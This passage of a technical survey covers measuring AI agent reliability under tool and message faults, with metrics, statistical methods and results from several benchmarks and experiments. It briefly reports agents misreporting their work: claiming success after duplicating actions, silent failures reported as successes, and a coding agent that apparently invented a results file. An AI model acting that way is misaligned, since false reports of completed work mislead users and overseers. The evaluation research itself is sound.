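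Recovery cost is the average amount of extra work in exposed runs compared with null runs of the same tasks. Testers can count it in calls, minutes or money. In Gupta's experiment, a fault led to 1.2 additional tool calls with ReAct and 1.8 with Reflexion. An agent that gives up immediately has a low recovery cost. Cost per success corrects for this by dividing the average work per run by the success rate. An agent that makes 10 calls per run and succeeds 80% of the time needs 12.5 calls per success, whereas one that makes 6 calls and succeeds 40% of the time needs 15.

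Pan and colleagues suggest measuring the time to detect a failure separately from the time to repair it. If a run reaches its time limit before the system recovers, the tester knows only that recovery would have taken longer than the limit, so counting the limit as the recovery time makes the average too low.

### Silent failures and stated confidence

A silent failure is a run in which the agent fails but reports success. A silent fault may cause one, but so may an explicit fault that the agent ignores. The usual measure is

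$$\text{silent share} = \frac{\text{failed runs reported as successes}}{\text{all failed runs}}$$

An agent can lower the share of its failures that are silent by failing more often and reporting it. For example, an agent that fails 10 of 100 runs, 5 of them silently, has a silent share of 50%. An agent that fails 40 of 100 runs, 10 of them silently, has a share of only 25% but misleads its users twice as often. Testers should therefore also report silent failures as a share of all runs.

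A lenient checker can miss silent failures or reward agents for ignoring the tools. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, one agent did a set of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its use of tools. Its answers may well have been correct, but the run doesn't show how it handles a broken tool. Runs with such low tool scores accounted for 16% of all task-fulfillment credit under faults and 5% in the null condition. After the researchers removed that credit, the measured loss from faults rose from 58% to 63%.

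Calibration measures whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task. The tester sorts the $N$ runs into groups with similar confidence and calculates

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\right|$$

where group $b$ has $n_b$ runs, a success rate of $\bar{y}_b$ and an average confidence of $\bar{c}_b$.

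An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence has a calibration error of 0, but its confidence gives no clue about which runs to check. A second agent succeeds equally often but states 95% confidence whenever it succeeds and 20% whenever it fails. Its calibration error is worse, at 0.08, but a person could find every failure by checking the low-confidence runs. The Brier score, the average of $(c_i - y_i)^2$ over all runs, captures this difference. Lower is better, and the first agent scores 0.16 while the second scores 0.01.

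Testers should calculate calibration separately for runs with and without faults. An agent that always states 90% confidence might succeed 90% of the time without faults and 60% of the time with them. Its calibration error would be 0 without faults and 0.30 with them. Pooling equal numbers of both runs would give an error of 0.15, which understates the agent's overconfidence under faults.

### Repetition, rewording and faults together

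Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* combines three sources of difficulty in one function, $R(k, \varepsilon, \lambda)$, which gives the average pass^k when testers reword requests with intensity $\varepsilon$ and inject faults with intensity $\lambda$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the changes to requests include synonyms and different date formats. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, they also include irrelevant details and corrections partway through the request. The correct final state stays the same despite these changes.

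The function is useful for organising a test, since real users may phrase a request oddly while a service is failing. Gupta had agents attempt 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. He ran each task twice at every combination of three rewording levels and two fault levels, with both ReAct and Reflexion. That made 480 runs each for Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Another 320 runs tested fault types separately, for a total of 1,280.

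Rewording reduced Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. Faults reduced success by 7.5% with ReAct and 10% with Reflexion. Gupta reports 96.9% with neither rewording nor faults, and 84.0% with heavy rewording and faults together. Gemini had 80 runs at each of those two settings, and no whole number of successes out of 80 gives either percentage, so the two figures aren't plain success rates and need to be treated with some caution.

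The experiment covers only a small part of the function. Two runs per setting allow no estimate beyond pass^2. With only two fault levels, 0 and 0.2, the results can't show whether reliability declines steadily or collapses. Newer models have long since replaced both models Gupta tested.

The comparison of fault types used 80 runs for each type. Agents succeeded in 79 runs with timeouts, 78 with partial replies, 77 with mixed faults and 75 with rate limits, which are refusals to answer because the agent has sent too many requests. These data don't support a ranking, because the best and worst results differ by only four runs, or 5 percentage points, and that gap is uncertain by about 6 points. Gupta nevertheless concludes that rate limits do the most damage and that a mixture of faults may help agents adapt.

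### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, use twelve metrics in four groups:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, follow the same order and consume similar resources.
- **Robustness:** how much of its accuracy an agent keeps under faults, changed data formats and reworded requests.
- **Predictability:** calibration, the ability to tell successes from failures, and the Brier score.
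- **Safety:** how often an agent breaks a rule and how serious the violations are.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from May 2026, and ran each task five times. The tasks were 165 general-assistant questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

The models were released over about 24 months. In that time, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and almost not at all on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but outcomes remained inconsistent between runs.

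Part of this result depends on how the metrics work. With $\hat{\rho}_i$ as the observed success rate on task $i$, outcome consistency over $M$ tasks works out as

$$1 - \frac{4}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat{\rho}_i\,(1-\hat{\rho}_i)$$

The consistency score is 1 for the predictable agent and 0.36 for the erratic one, but it is also 1 for an agent that always fails. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore becomes less consistent by this measure. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Using only five runs per task also inflates the score, so the erratic agent would get 0.49 on average instead of 0.36.

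The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. It excludes safety because averaging could hide a rare disaster. Most models already scored close to the maximum on resistance to faults and to changed data formats. Together these two metrics make up two-ninths of the overall score, so that part could rise only slightly, however much the models improved.

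The near-perfect fault scores need particular care. The researchers gave each call a 20% chance of a fault, but in their published pseudocode the software around the tool then retries the call up to three times before the agent sees anything. These retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so the chance that a fault reaches the agent is

$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$$

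or about 2% per call. In a task with ten calls, an agent would see at least one fault 19% of the time, compared with 89% if every fault reached it. About nine in ten of the injected faults were also explicit errors, such as timeouts, and the rest were incomplete, malformed or empty replies. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the scores show that agents with good automatic retries cope well with brief faults. They say little about what a model does when a fault gets through.

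### Comparing two agents fairly

In a fair comparison, both agents attempt the same tasks under the same fault schedules. The tester subtracts one agent's score from the other's on each task and then averages the differences. This paired comparison removes the effect of some tasks being harder than others. *OpenGameEval* (2026), which has agents program games, calculated that with its 84 tasks, a paired comparison of a typical pair of models has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 9.2 percentage points. An unpaired comparison needs a difference of 18.3 points for the same chance.

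McNemar's test is a standard way to compare two agents when each runs every task once. It uses only the tasks on which one agent succeeds and the other fails. Suppose one dispatch agent succeeds on 9 tasks where a second fails, and the second succeeds on 3 where the first fails. If the agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the first agent is better.

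Iannillo and colleagues use the null condition as their baseline and subtract each null score from the score for the same task and seed with faults on. Repeating the baseline shows how much scores vary between identical runs. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reran an unchanged agent on the same customer-service tasks three days later. The average score didn't change, but the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −7.0 to +7.3 points, so a 3-point drop under faults on those tasks would be very weak evidence that the faults had an effect.

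Some tests, including *SSCBench*, inject faults only into tasks that the agent has already solved without them. This makes sense because a fault can't explain a failure on a task that the agent could never do. But a tester who uses this selection to measure a drop in success can overestimate the drop. The erratic agent solves 80% of tasks on its first attempt. If it retries only the tasks it solved, again with no faults, it solves 80% of them, which looks like a loss of 20 points from 100%. The tester therefore needs fresh null runs of the selected tasks for comparison. The problem matters less for *SSCBench*, which mainly measures how often agents rely on a false fact.

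Runs in which no fault fired raise a harder question. Suppose two agents each complete 200 runs, and both succeed 90% of the time when they meet no fault:

| | Cautious agent | Busy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed runs | 80 | 160 |
| Success in exposed runs | 60% | 70% |
| Success in unexposed runs | 90% | 90% |
| Success in all runs | 78% | 74% |

The busy agent handles faults better, but the cautious agent is more reliable overall because it makes fewer calls and so encounters fewer faults. If the tester reported only runs in which an agent encountered a fault, the results would leave out this advantage.

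Iannillo and colleagues found no injected fault in 55 of their 450 runs with injection enabled. Leaving those runs out increased the drop in task-completion scores from 60% to 67%. In 17 of the 55, the agent had produced a plausible answer without calling any tool, so they aren't a random sample and can't serve as a control group. Testers should therefore report both results. The result for all runs shows what a user would experience under that fault profile, and the result for runs with faults shows how an agent copes once a fault reaches it.

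### How much data a comparison needs

For two agents with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured in $n$ independent runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends on either side by about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

When two agents each succeed in about 90% of 400 independent runs, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their success rates is about 4.2 percentage points. If one agent scores 91% and the other 89%, the tester can't tell from these runs which is better.

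*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) uses the rule that each agent needs about $16 \times \text{variance} / \text{gap}^2$ runs for an 80% chance of detecting a given gap. A single pass-or-fail run at 90% success has a variance of 0.09, so detecting a 5-point gap takes about 576 runs per agent, and detecting a 2-point gap takes about 3,600. Pairing can reduce these numbers.

Both formulas assume independent runs, but five runs of one task aren't as informative as single runs of five tasks. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty. With $M$ tasks and $N$ runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is

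$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\overline{\rho(1-\rho)}}{N}\right)$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true success probabilities across tasks, and the bar marks an average over tasks. More runs shrink only the second term. In their simulated example, with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating all 400 runs as independent gave 2.5 points, about a third of the correct value.

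In the dispatch test, with 40 tasks and five runs of each, the erratic agent's score of 80% would have a standard error of 2.8 points. The predictable agent's 80% would have a standard error of 6.3 points, because its score depends entirely on which tasks the tester happened to choose. These standard errors apply if the company wants to know how the agents would do on new tasks of the same kind. If it cares only about those 40 tasks, the predictable agent's score has no uncertainty, since another run would give the same result.

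Testers can account for repeated runs by resampling whole tasks. *DeltaScience* resampled its 65 tasks 5,000 times, drawing 65 each time with repeats allowed and keeping every agent's results for each task together. The spread of the differences between two agents' results gave a confidence interval for each pair, and 45 of the 55 pairs were clearly different. Tasks may also be related to each other. The 84 tasks in *OpenGameEval* share 11 game worlds, so the researchers repeated the calculation by resampling whole worlds and found almost no change. A tester who generates 40 dispatch tasks from a few templates should also resample whole templates.

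Failures can cluster in time as well. Pan and colleagues analysed how often people or software took Waymo's test cars out of autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. The monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. The rate per mile appeared to be falling slightly when they assumed independence, but they could not distinguish the trend from zero after allowing for the extra variation.

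Testers should also decide in advance which measure matters most. Comparing two identical agents on nine measures at five severities would produce about two "significant" differences by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

When a test produces no failures, the usual standard error is zero, but Milletarì and Kundu warn that this doesn't prove the agent never fails. If the true failure rate is $q$, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs is $(1-q)^{300}$. This is below 5% only if $q$ is above about 1%, so 300 runs without a failure rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but they don't rule out lower rates.

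The limit is often weaker in a stress test. At 10% severity, only 41% of the dispatch agent's runs contain a fault, so 300 runs include about 123 with faults. If none of those 123 fail, the tester can rule out a failure rate above about 2.4% for runs with faults. If the 300 runs are five runs each of 60 tasks, and failure depends mainly on the task, the tester effectively has only 60 independent observations and can't rule out that the agent would fail on one new task in 25.

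## Experiments in which an agent's tools fail

Agents with faulty tools succeed almost as often as agents with working ones in some experiments, but fail most of their tasks in others. The type of fault explains much of the difference, because an error message that appears once is far easier to handle than a tool that stays broken or a wrong value that looks normal. Automatic retries explain much of the rest, since they can clear a fault before it reaches the model.

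### Four kinds of fault on the same tasks

ToolMaze, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, compares four kinds of fault on the same 400 tasks. Its 270 simulated tools imitate real services such as weather reports, flight booking and smart-home controls. The researchers built each task in reverse, writing the user request last. A language model first linked several tools into a graph, where each node is a tool call and each arrow carries one tool's output to the next. The researchers then listed every valid route through the graph, and a model wrote a user request that called for those steps. As a check, another model had to reconstruct the steps from the request alone.

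A quarter of the tasks are chains of five to seven tool calls with no alternative route. In another quarter, a step has a direct substitute, such as a second weather service. In a third quarter, the substitute is a separate sequence of several tools. The hardest quarter combines several such branches and averages 11 calls. Because the testers have a list of every valid route, they can check whether an agent found a way around a fault and count the calls it wasted.

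Each task runs once without faults and once with each kind of fault, which makes 2,000 test cases. An explicit fault returns an error such as "Gateway Timeout", while a silent fault returns a well-formed reply with something wrong in it. Either kind can affect only the first call to a tool or every call.

A model wrote the silent faults in ToolMaze and was instructed to make each one detectable by common sense, without looking anything up. The examples in its instructions include weather for Tokyo when the agent asked about Beijing, a count of ten items beside an empty list, and a confirmed booking with no booking number.

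An agent can pass by repeating the call if the fault affects only that call. If the fault lasts, the agent has to take another route. A plain chain of calls has no other route, so the correct outcome is to stop and report the problem.

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models that were current in mid-2026. Without faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 77% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 71.25%. The table shows their results with faults, both with standard instructions and with a warning that tools might fail.

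| Tasks passed | Claude, no warning | Claude, warned | Gemini, no warning | Gemini, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error, first call only | 49% | 75.5% | 59.75% | 65.25% |
| Explicit error, every call | 27% | 39.5% | 30% | 42.5% |
| Silent fault, first call only | 5.75% | 27.75% | 6.75% | 43.25% |
| Silent fault, every call | 6% | 25.25% | 9% | 34% |

Claude's drop from 77% to 49% is surprising because retrying the failed call once would have cleared the fault. Under the same faults, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell only from 69.75% to 68%, and three Qwen models hardly changed. But with silent faults, none of these four models passed more than 12% of the tasks.

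The damage from a lasting error depended on how hard the error was to get around. When a step had a direct substitute, Claude passed 55% of tasks with a lasting error and 57% with a temporary one. When it had to find a separate sequence of tools, it passed 23% with a lasting error and 61% with a temporary one. In the plain chains, where it only had to stop and say so, it passed 6%.

### What a warning can do

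The warning included an instruction to judge whether each reply made sense and a note that other combinations of tools might work. If nothing did, agents were to stop and report the problem. With the warning, Claude recovered from a single explicit error often enough to nearly match its fault-free score.

Part of the improvement comes from telling agents how the benchmark would score them. The standard instructions require the agent to complete every part of the request and include nothing about stopping. In plain chains with a lasting explicit error, where stopping is the right outcome, the warning raised Gemini's pass rate from 9% to 60%. A tester who used only the standard instructions might conclude that Gemini couldn't recognise a dead end, when the main reason it kept going was that it hadn't been told it could stop.

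Even warned agents handled silent faults badly. Zhu and colleagues calculated recovery rates using only the runs in which the fault reached the agent. Averaged over the nine warned models, the rate was 81% for temporary explicit errors and 28% for temporary silent faults. When the faults were lasting, it was 38% for explicit errors and 18% for silent faults. The average of the two gaps is 37 percentage points. The gap is smaller for lasting faults mainly because agents already did poorly with lasting explicit errors.

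Kraishan also tried a warning, one line asking the agent to check briefly whether each result was what it expected. It changed the share of faults that agents noticed by 0.6 percentage points for one Claude model and 2.5 for its reasoning version, both within chance. His wrong values were harder to spot than those in ToolMaze. They included a number shifted by 20% to 60% and a list with one item missing, like Bob's flights. His instruction was also vaguer and didn't say what to do about a bad result. Either difference could explain why the warning failed, and the two experiments can't separate them.

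### Tools that stay broken

Iannillo and colleagues tested agents with their injector, MCP-Injector, and the fault profile they had drawn from public bug reports. They gave the agents 25 tasks, each using the tools of one real server. They combined two of OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, with three kinds of agent software. Each combination attempted every task three times with faults, three times with the injector idle and three times without it:

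$$2 \times 3 \times 25 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}350 \text{ runs}$$

Faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Agents still finished 88% to 97% of their runs with faults, depending on the model and software, so most of the loss came from poor answers and only a little from runs that crashed or timed out. Among runs that finished both with and without faults, the score still fell by 57%.

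The damage varied widely between tasks. Scores fell by 97% on a task that needed live data about game trends but by only 19% on unit conversion, which a model can often do from memory. Where a broken tool was the only source of the data, even a perfect agent could only report the failure. The drop to 3.23 therefore reflects both how much the tasks depended on the broken tools and how well the agents coped.

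The agent software may also have affected the results. One program made a plan in each round and usually tried a different tool after a failure. Agents built with LangChain or the OpenAI Agents SDK more often stopped calling tools and wrote an answer. Under faults, the planning program lost 0.93 points more than LangChain (95% interval 0.01 to 1.86). The OpenAI software lost 0.84 points more than LangChain, but the interval just included zero.

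The planning program also encountered far more faults than the others, which could explain its extra loss. The number of faults doesn't explain the OpenAI software's result, because it encountered slightly fewer than LangChain. Iannillo and colleagues describe the evidence that the software had an effect as suggestive, which seems right.

### Whether larger models cope better

Iannillo and colleagues conclude that scale "does not purchase fault tolerance" for the two models they tested. The agents kept about 40% of their fault-free score overall, and the researchers found no difference between the models in the share kept. However, the 95% interval for that difference runs from −39 to +37 points, so the data are also consistent with a large advantage for either model.

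Without faults, the tasks were also too easy to separate the models. The smaller model scored 8.13 on the runs it finished and the larger one 8.37, and in some baselines the smaller one scored higher, so the larger model had little advantage for faults to remove. With faults, the larger model finished fewer runs, 91.1% against 95.6%. About half of that gap existed without faults, and nearly all of the larger model's unfinished runs hit the time limit. The researchers ran both models on consumer Apple computers, so faster hardware might narrow the gap.

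The ToolMaze evidence comes from a line fitted to results from six open-weight models. Zhu and colleagues report that a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a 17.85-point increase in task success without faults, but only a 4.88-point increase in recovery from faults. They conclude that ordinary task performance improves 3.66 times as fast with size as fault recovery does.

This ratio doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the six models come from four developers who trained them differently. Two of them, from the Qwen3.5 family, allow a cleaner comparison. The larger has 397 billion parameters and the smaller 35 billion:

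| Without a warning | Qwen3.5, 35 billion | Qwen3.5, 397 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed without faults | 41.5% | 42% |
| Average recovery rate over the four faults | 29.5% | 29.6% |

An elevenfold increase in size did not noticeably improve either figure, so the steep line for fault-free success must come mostly from differences between developers. Two models are too few to show that size never helps, but the fit is not a good basis for predicting how much a larger model would gain.

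Extra reasoning does not clearly help agents handle faults either. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 percentage points more often, but both groups recovered about equally often.

Some models are less fragile than others. With a warning, Gemini passed 43.25% of ToolMaze's tasks with a temporary silent fault, while the three Qwen models passed between 7.5% and 11.25%. It is unclear how much of Gemini's advantage comes from size and how much from training.

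### Faults in the model's own replies

AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* describes software that alters the model's replies before the agent's program reads them. It can inject server errors, timeouts, empty replies, replies cut to 30% of their length, garbled text and text in the wrong format. Each fault can affect the model's text or its tool calls, and can occur once, on every call, on 30% of calls or on the first three calls. These choices give 48 settings, and 17 more combine faults or place them at particular points.

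The developers tested four multi-agent programs on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with four different models. They averaged the drop in success over the fault settings:

| Drop in success, percentage points | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder (a pipeline) | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD (a debate between agents) | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
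| AutoGen (a conversation) | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC (repeated revision) | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

MapCoder lost more than twice as much as most of the others with every model. Each stage of a pipeline builds on the previous stage's output, so one damaged reply can spoil everything after it.

The AgentChaos results support the conclusion that this pipeline was fragile whichever model it used. The paper makes the broader claim that architecture determines robustness and model capability doesn't, because the programs rank identically with all four models. Its figures contradict the claim about rankings, since EvoMAC lost the least with Claude but more than MAD and AutoGen with each of the other three models.

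The averages also combine very different situations, so a different mix of settings would change them. After a single server error, an agent only has to retry once, but no agent can work if every reply is an error. A fifth program, a single coding agent, lost only 0.87 points, but it worked on a different benchmark, so its design may not explain the smaller loss.

Replies that were cut short reduced success more than server errors or timeouts did, and diagnosing them afterwards was only 4.3% accurate. This fits the pattern in ToolMaze. An agent usually retries after an error message, but it can mistake a shortened reply for a complete one and use it in the next step.

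### Why the results disagree

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton found that most models kept nearly all of their accuracy under faults. This result differs from those of ToolMaze and the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, mostly because a simple automatic retry would affect the faults in each experiment differently.

In ToolMaze, if the agent's software retried failed calls, the model would never see a temporary explicit error. Retrying would not fix a lasting error, and a silent fault would not trigger a retry. Of the 1,905 faults that Iannillo and colleagues injected, 1,896 were permanent, so retrying could have helped in almost no cases. With the retries in the Princeton pseudocode, by contrast, an agent would face a fault in only about 19% of ten-call tasks.

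This alone can turn a poor result into an excellent one. With one passing explicit error in every task, unwarned Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 49/77, or 64%, of its fault-free success. Suppose the same agent met such an error in only 19% of its tasks. It would keep

$$0.81 \times 1 + 0.19 \times 0.64 = 0.93$$

of its success. The model would be exactly as good or bad at handling errors as before, but a tester would report 93% retention instead of 64%.

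The type of fault affects how often agents pass, even when the agents and software stay the same. *AgentCheck* tested five agent configurations ten times on each type of fault. On average, they passed 9.2 of ten runs with faults in a tool's execution and 4.75 of ten with faults in the quality of its data. Two configurations based on Gemini each passed all 40 runs with execution faults but only 19 of 40 with data faults.

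How testers define success can also hide damage. Kraishan compared the final state of each faulty run with that of a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched 63.3% of the time. Runs with a timeout matched a fault-free run 59.6% of the time, and runs with a silently altered value 60.4%, both within normal variation. Only a missing tool, which gives an agent little reason to repeat the call, clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%.

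Silently wrong values therefore caused almost no measured harm in this experiment but severe harm in ToolMaze. Kraishan measures only what agents changed in the simulated world, so an agent that reads a wrong balance and repeats it to the user still leaves the final state correct. The same behaviour would fail in ToolMaze, where the agent must recover from the bad reply.

### How an error reaches the model

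When retries don't clear an error, the model has to decide what to do next. At each step, the agent's software sends the model the whole conversation, including the text of the error, which usually appears where the tool's result would go. Woo and colleagues tested whether moving this text changes the model's decision.

The researchers wrote 60 scenarios with three kinds of error. After a dropped connection, the right action was to repeat the call. After an error about an empty field, it was to fill in the field and try again. After a refusal of permission, it was to stop and tell the user. The software was deterministic, so any difference between two runs of a scenario came from how the researchers presented the error.

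When the error appeared in its usual place, five of six models retried the call after at most 37% of temporary failures. The researchers then deleted the failed call and described it in a note added to the user's message. With this change, the same five models almost always retried or corrected the call when appropriate.

Deleting the failed call had a serious side effect on Llama-3.1-8B, which kept calling tools after it was refused permission. Adding an order not to call any tool again had no effect in 60 attempts. When the researchers instead kept the failed exchange and put a new user message after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60 attempts. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly 95% of the time with the error in its usual place, 2% with the failed call deleted, and 100% with the call kept and the note in a new message.

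Keeping the failed call and adding a new message worked best on average. Nearly all of the advantage over deletion came from the two Llama models, and one Qwen model did slightly worse with this method. Developers should therefore test different ways of presenting errors on the model their agent uses.

Woo and colleagues also built this form into the software that runs the models, adding a sentence of advice such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." The software had to identify errors from their wording, and it gave the correct advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. It still raised the pass rate on those errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Another program, which was given the type of every injected fault, raised the pass rate by a further 16.8 and 18.5 points respectively, even though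 it left its advice in the tool's result. Accurate information about an error may therefore matter more than where the error appears.

The new form had no measurable effect on Kraishan's tasks, but it helped in a small test where a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. Without the note, the agent reported the problem in 7 of 12 runs, and in 5 it wrote a results file whose contents it must have invented. With the note, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and invented nothing.

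The study tested only open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the effects could be smaller in stronger models. The researchers also acknowledge that following the advice to retry can be dangerous. Their controlled scenarios used tools that only read data, but repeating a payment can charge someone twice.

### A payment without a confirmation

Suppose an agent has to charge a customer 80 dollars and gets a timeout. As with Bob's booking, either the request or only its confirmation may have got lost. Or the request may be stuck in a queue and go through in a minute or two.

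The number of charges depends on what it does next:

| The agent's next step | Request lost | Confirmation lost | Request still on its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sends the request again | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Looks for the charge, and sends again if there is none | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sends again with the same idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An action is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. An idempotency key is a label attached to a request so that the service carries out the request at most once and answers any repeat with the original result.

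Checking for the charge before retrying fails when the first request is still on its way. The agent finds no charge and sends the request again, and both go through. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone can't solve this problem unless there is a known limit on the delay. Until a delayed request arrives, the agent can't distinguish it from a lost one, so an agent that would eventually retry after a lost request will also retry after a long enough delay.

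Li tested nine models on six simulated services, including billing, email and support tickets. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the newest in any of these experiments. Li told the agents to perform each action exactly once, then counted the actions the services had actually carried out.

When only the confirmation was missing, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked first. Two weaker models repeated it in 18% of runs. This is evidence that stronger models handle some faults better.

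When the request was still on its way, the same six models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 25% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 68%. All 123 runs in which an agent waited at least a minute before trying again ended in a duplicate. Nearly all of these agents had waited as long as the service's documentation said its records needed to update. They counted from the error, but the delayed request hadn't yet been carried out.

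In some runs, the network delivered a request twice and the agent received an ordinary success message. With the strongest models, 74% of these runs produced duplicates. Only a key sent with the original request could have prevented this, because any decision the agent made after the reply came too late.

Keys mattered much more than the choice of model in these cases. At first, only billing and one social network accepted them. When Li added keys to every service that needed them, four models attached one in 98% of runs with faults. Duplicates from delayed requests fell from 61% to 9%, and duplicates from double delivery fell from 74% to 7%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried, for example by adding "-retry1" to it. The 432 retries with the original key produced no duplicates.

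Waiting was a poor substitute for keys when delays varied widely. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, software that waited up to an hour before checking got 84% of runs exactly right, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. When the software attached keys automatically, it got 94% exactly right, and the average run took 1.5 simulated minutes.

These results also affect how to read the Princeton scores, because automatic retries look very good when the tools only fetch information. In Li's experiment, agents did every action exactly once in 72% of runs, but in only 50% when software automatically repeated calls after timeouts and server errors. Testers who only checked that each required action had happened would have missed most of this drop. The agents' own reports wouldn't have helped either, because they reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated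 an action.

### Why harmless repetition is not recovery

Keys prevent double charges, but they don't show whether a charge went through. Suppose the agent's software crashes just after the payment service charges the card. When the software restarts, it can safely repeat the request only if it still has a record of the request and its key. Without that record, the company may keep the order on hold even though the customer has paid.

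*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tests a system with its safeguards switched on and off. The full system writes each planned action in a ledger before sending it and gives it a permanent ID, which the receiving service uses to reject repeats. After a crash, the system checks with the service what happened and updates the ledger, a step Xu calls reconciliation. The tests replayed 96 stored model outputs, so they evaluated the software around the model and not the model's decisions.

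Xu ran 7,513 trials on a Windows computer and the same number on a Linux one. The counts below were identical on both:

| Version of the system | Result |
|---|---|
| Simple versions without a ledger or protection against repeats | 117 of 200 actions repeated after a crash or a second delivery |
| Full system | 0 of 200 repeated |
| Full system without reconciliation | 0 of 200 repeated, but all 100 crashes after an action left its outcome unknown |
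| Full system without the ledger and related functions | 0 of 300 repeated, but only 200 of 300 recoveries succeeded |

In the third row, the receiving service prevented every duplicate, but the agent's side never determined what had happened. In a later test with lost or late replies, Xu saw the same result in all 199 trials that finished without reconciliation.

This is consistent with Li's proof that keys are enough, because the proof assumes that something keeps resending the request with the same key until an answer arrives. Xu's system without reconciliation didn't do this. A key makes it safe to repeat a request, but other software has to record the request and then either resend it or check its status.

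Xu's trials reused 24 constructed cases many times, so a result of 100 out of 100 shows how the design behaves but doesn't estimate how often it would fail in real use. Xu also built both the agent's system and the service it called, and a real service might answer questions about past actions less reliably.

Full protection also slowed the system. On Windows, the full version completed 3 operations per second, compared with about 21 for the simplest version. The full version did not mark an action as finished until it had saved evidence of the result, so when Xu made that step fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

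A checker that only counted charges would give the version without reconciliation a perfect score. To detect that version's problem, the checker has to compare what the payment service did with what the agent's system recorded it as doing after each run.

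## Experiments with impaired messages between agents and robots

When a tool fails, one agent has to deal with it. In a team, each agent's output becomes another agent's input, so a damaged message can mislead agents that never encountered the original fault. In experiments on language-model teams, simulated robots and connected vehicles, the effects ranged from no damage to almost total failure. Much of the difference depends on whether the receiver can get the same information another way.

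### From network trouble to what an agent sees

*When Messages Go Wrong* covers more than 29,000 runs of language-model teams on 100 tasks, such as shopping on a simulated website, repairing software and office work. In 3,600 of these runs, the researchers disturbed the agents' underlying network and recorded what the receiving agent saw.

In 36.0% of the disturbed runs, the receiver saw none of the symptoms the researchers were tracking. A fixed delay produced a late message in 58.3% of cases and a timeout in the other 41.7%. Packet loss, jitter, brief partitions and broken connections also caused timeouts, so an agent can't infer the cause from a timeout. Corrupted packets never led an agent to accept corrupted content. Duplicated packets never produced duplicated messages, but software that retried a request did.

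These results fit the way TCP filters out damaged and repeated packets. For their main experiment, the researchers altered the agents' messages directly.

### Three teams and six faults

The main experiment compared three ways of organising a team:

- **Sequential:** A planner sends a request to a worker. The worker sends its evidence to a verifier, which reports to an agent that makes the final decision.
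- **Hierarchical:** A supervisor delegates the task to a worker, then checks the worker's evidence and decides.
- **Flat:** The team has the same chain as the sequential one, plus a direct link that carries the worker's evidence to the deciding agent.

Faults could hit the request to the worker, the observation that a tool or website sends back, or the handover of the worker's evidence. The main experiment used one request fault, in which the request never arrives, and five handover faults. The evidence could get lost, miss its deadline, arrive with parts missing, arrive with its meaning changed, or give way to an old message. With a fault-free condition, three models and three repetitions, this made

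$$100 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 7 = 18{,}900 \text{ runs}$$

Of the 16,200 scheduled faults, 15,882 reached their target, and 80.2% of those runs failed. Some would have failed anyway, so the researchers also calculated failure rates for only the tasks that the same team had completed without a fault. The sequential and hierarchical teams failed about 97% of these tasks when a fault occurred. The flat team failed between 37% and 62%, depending on the model.

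### Failures without a warning
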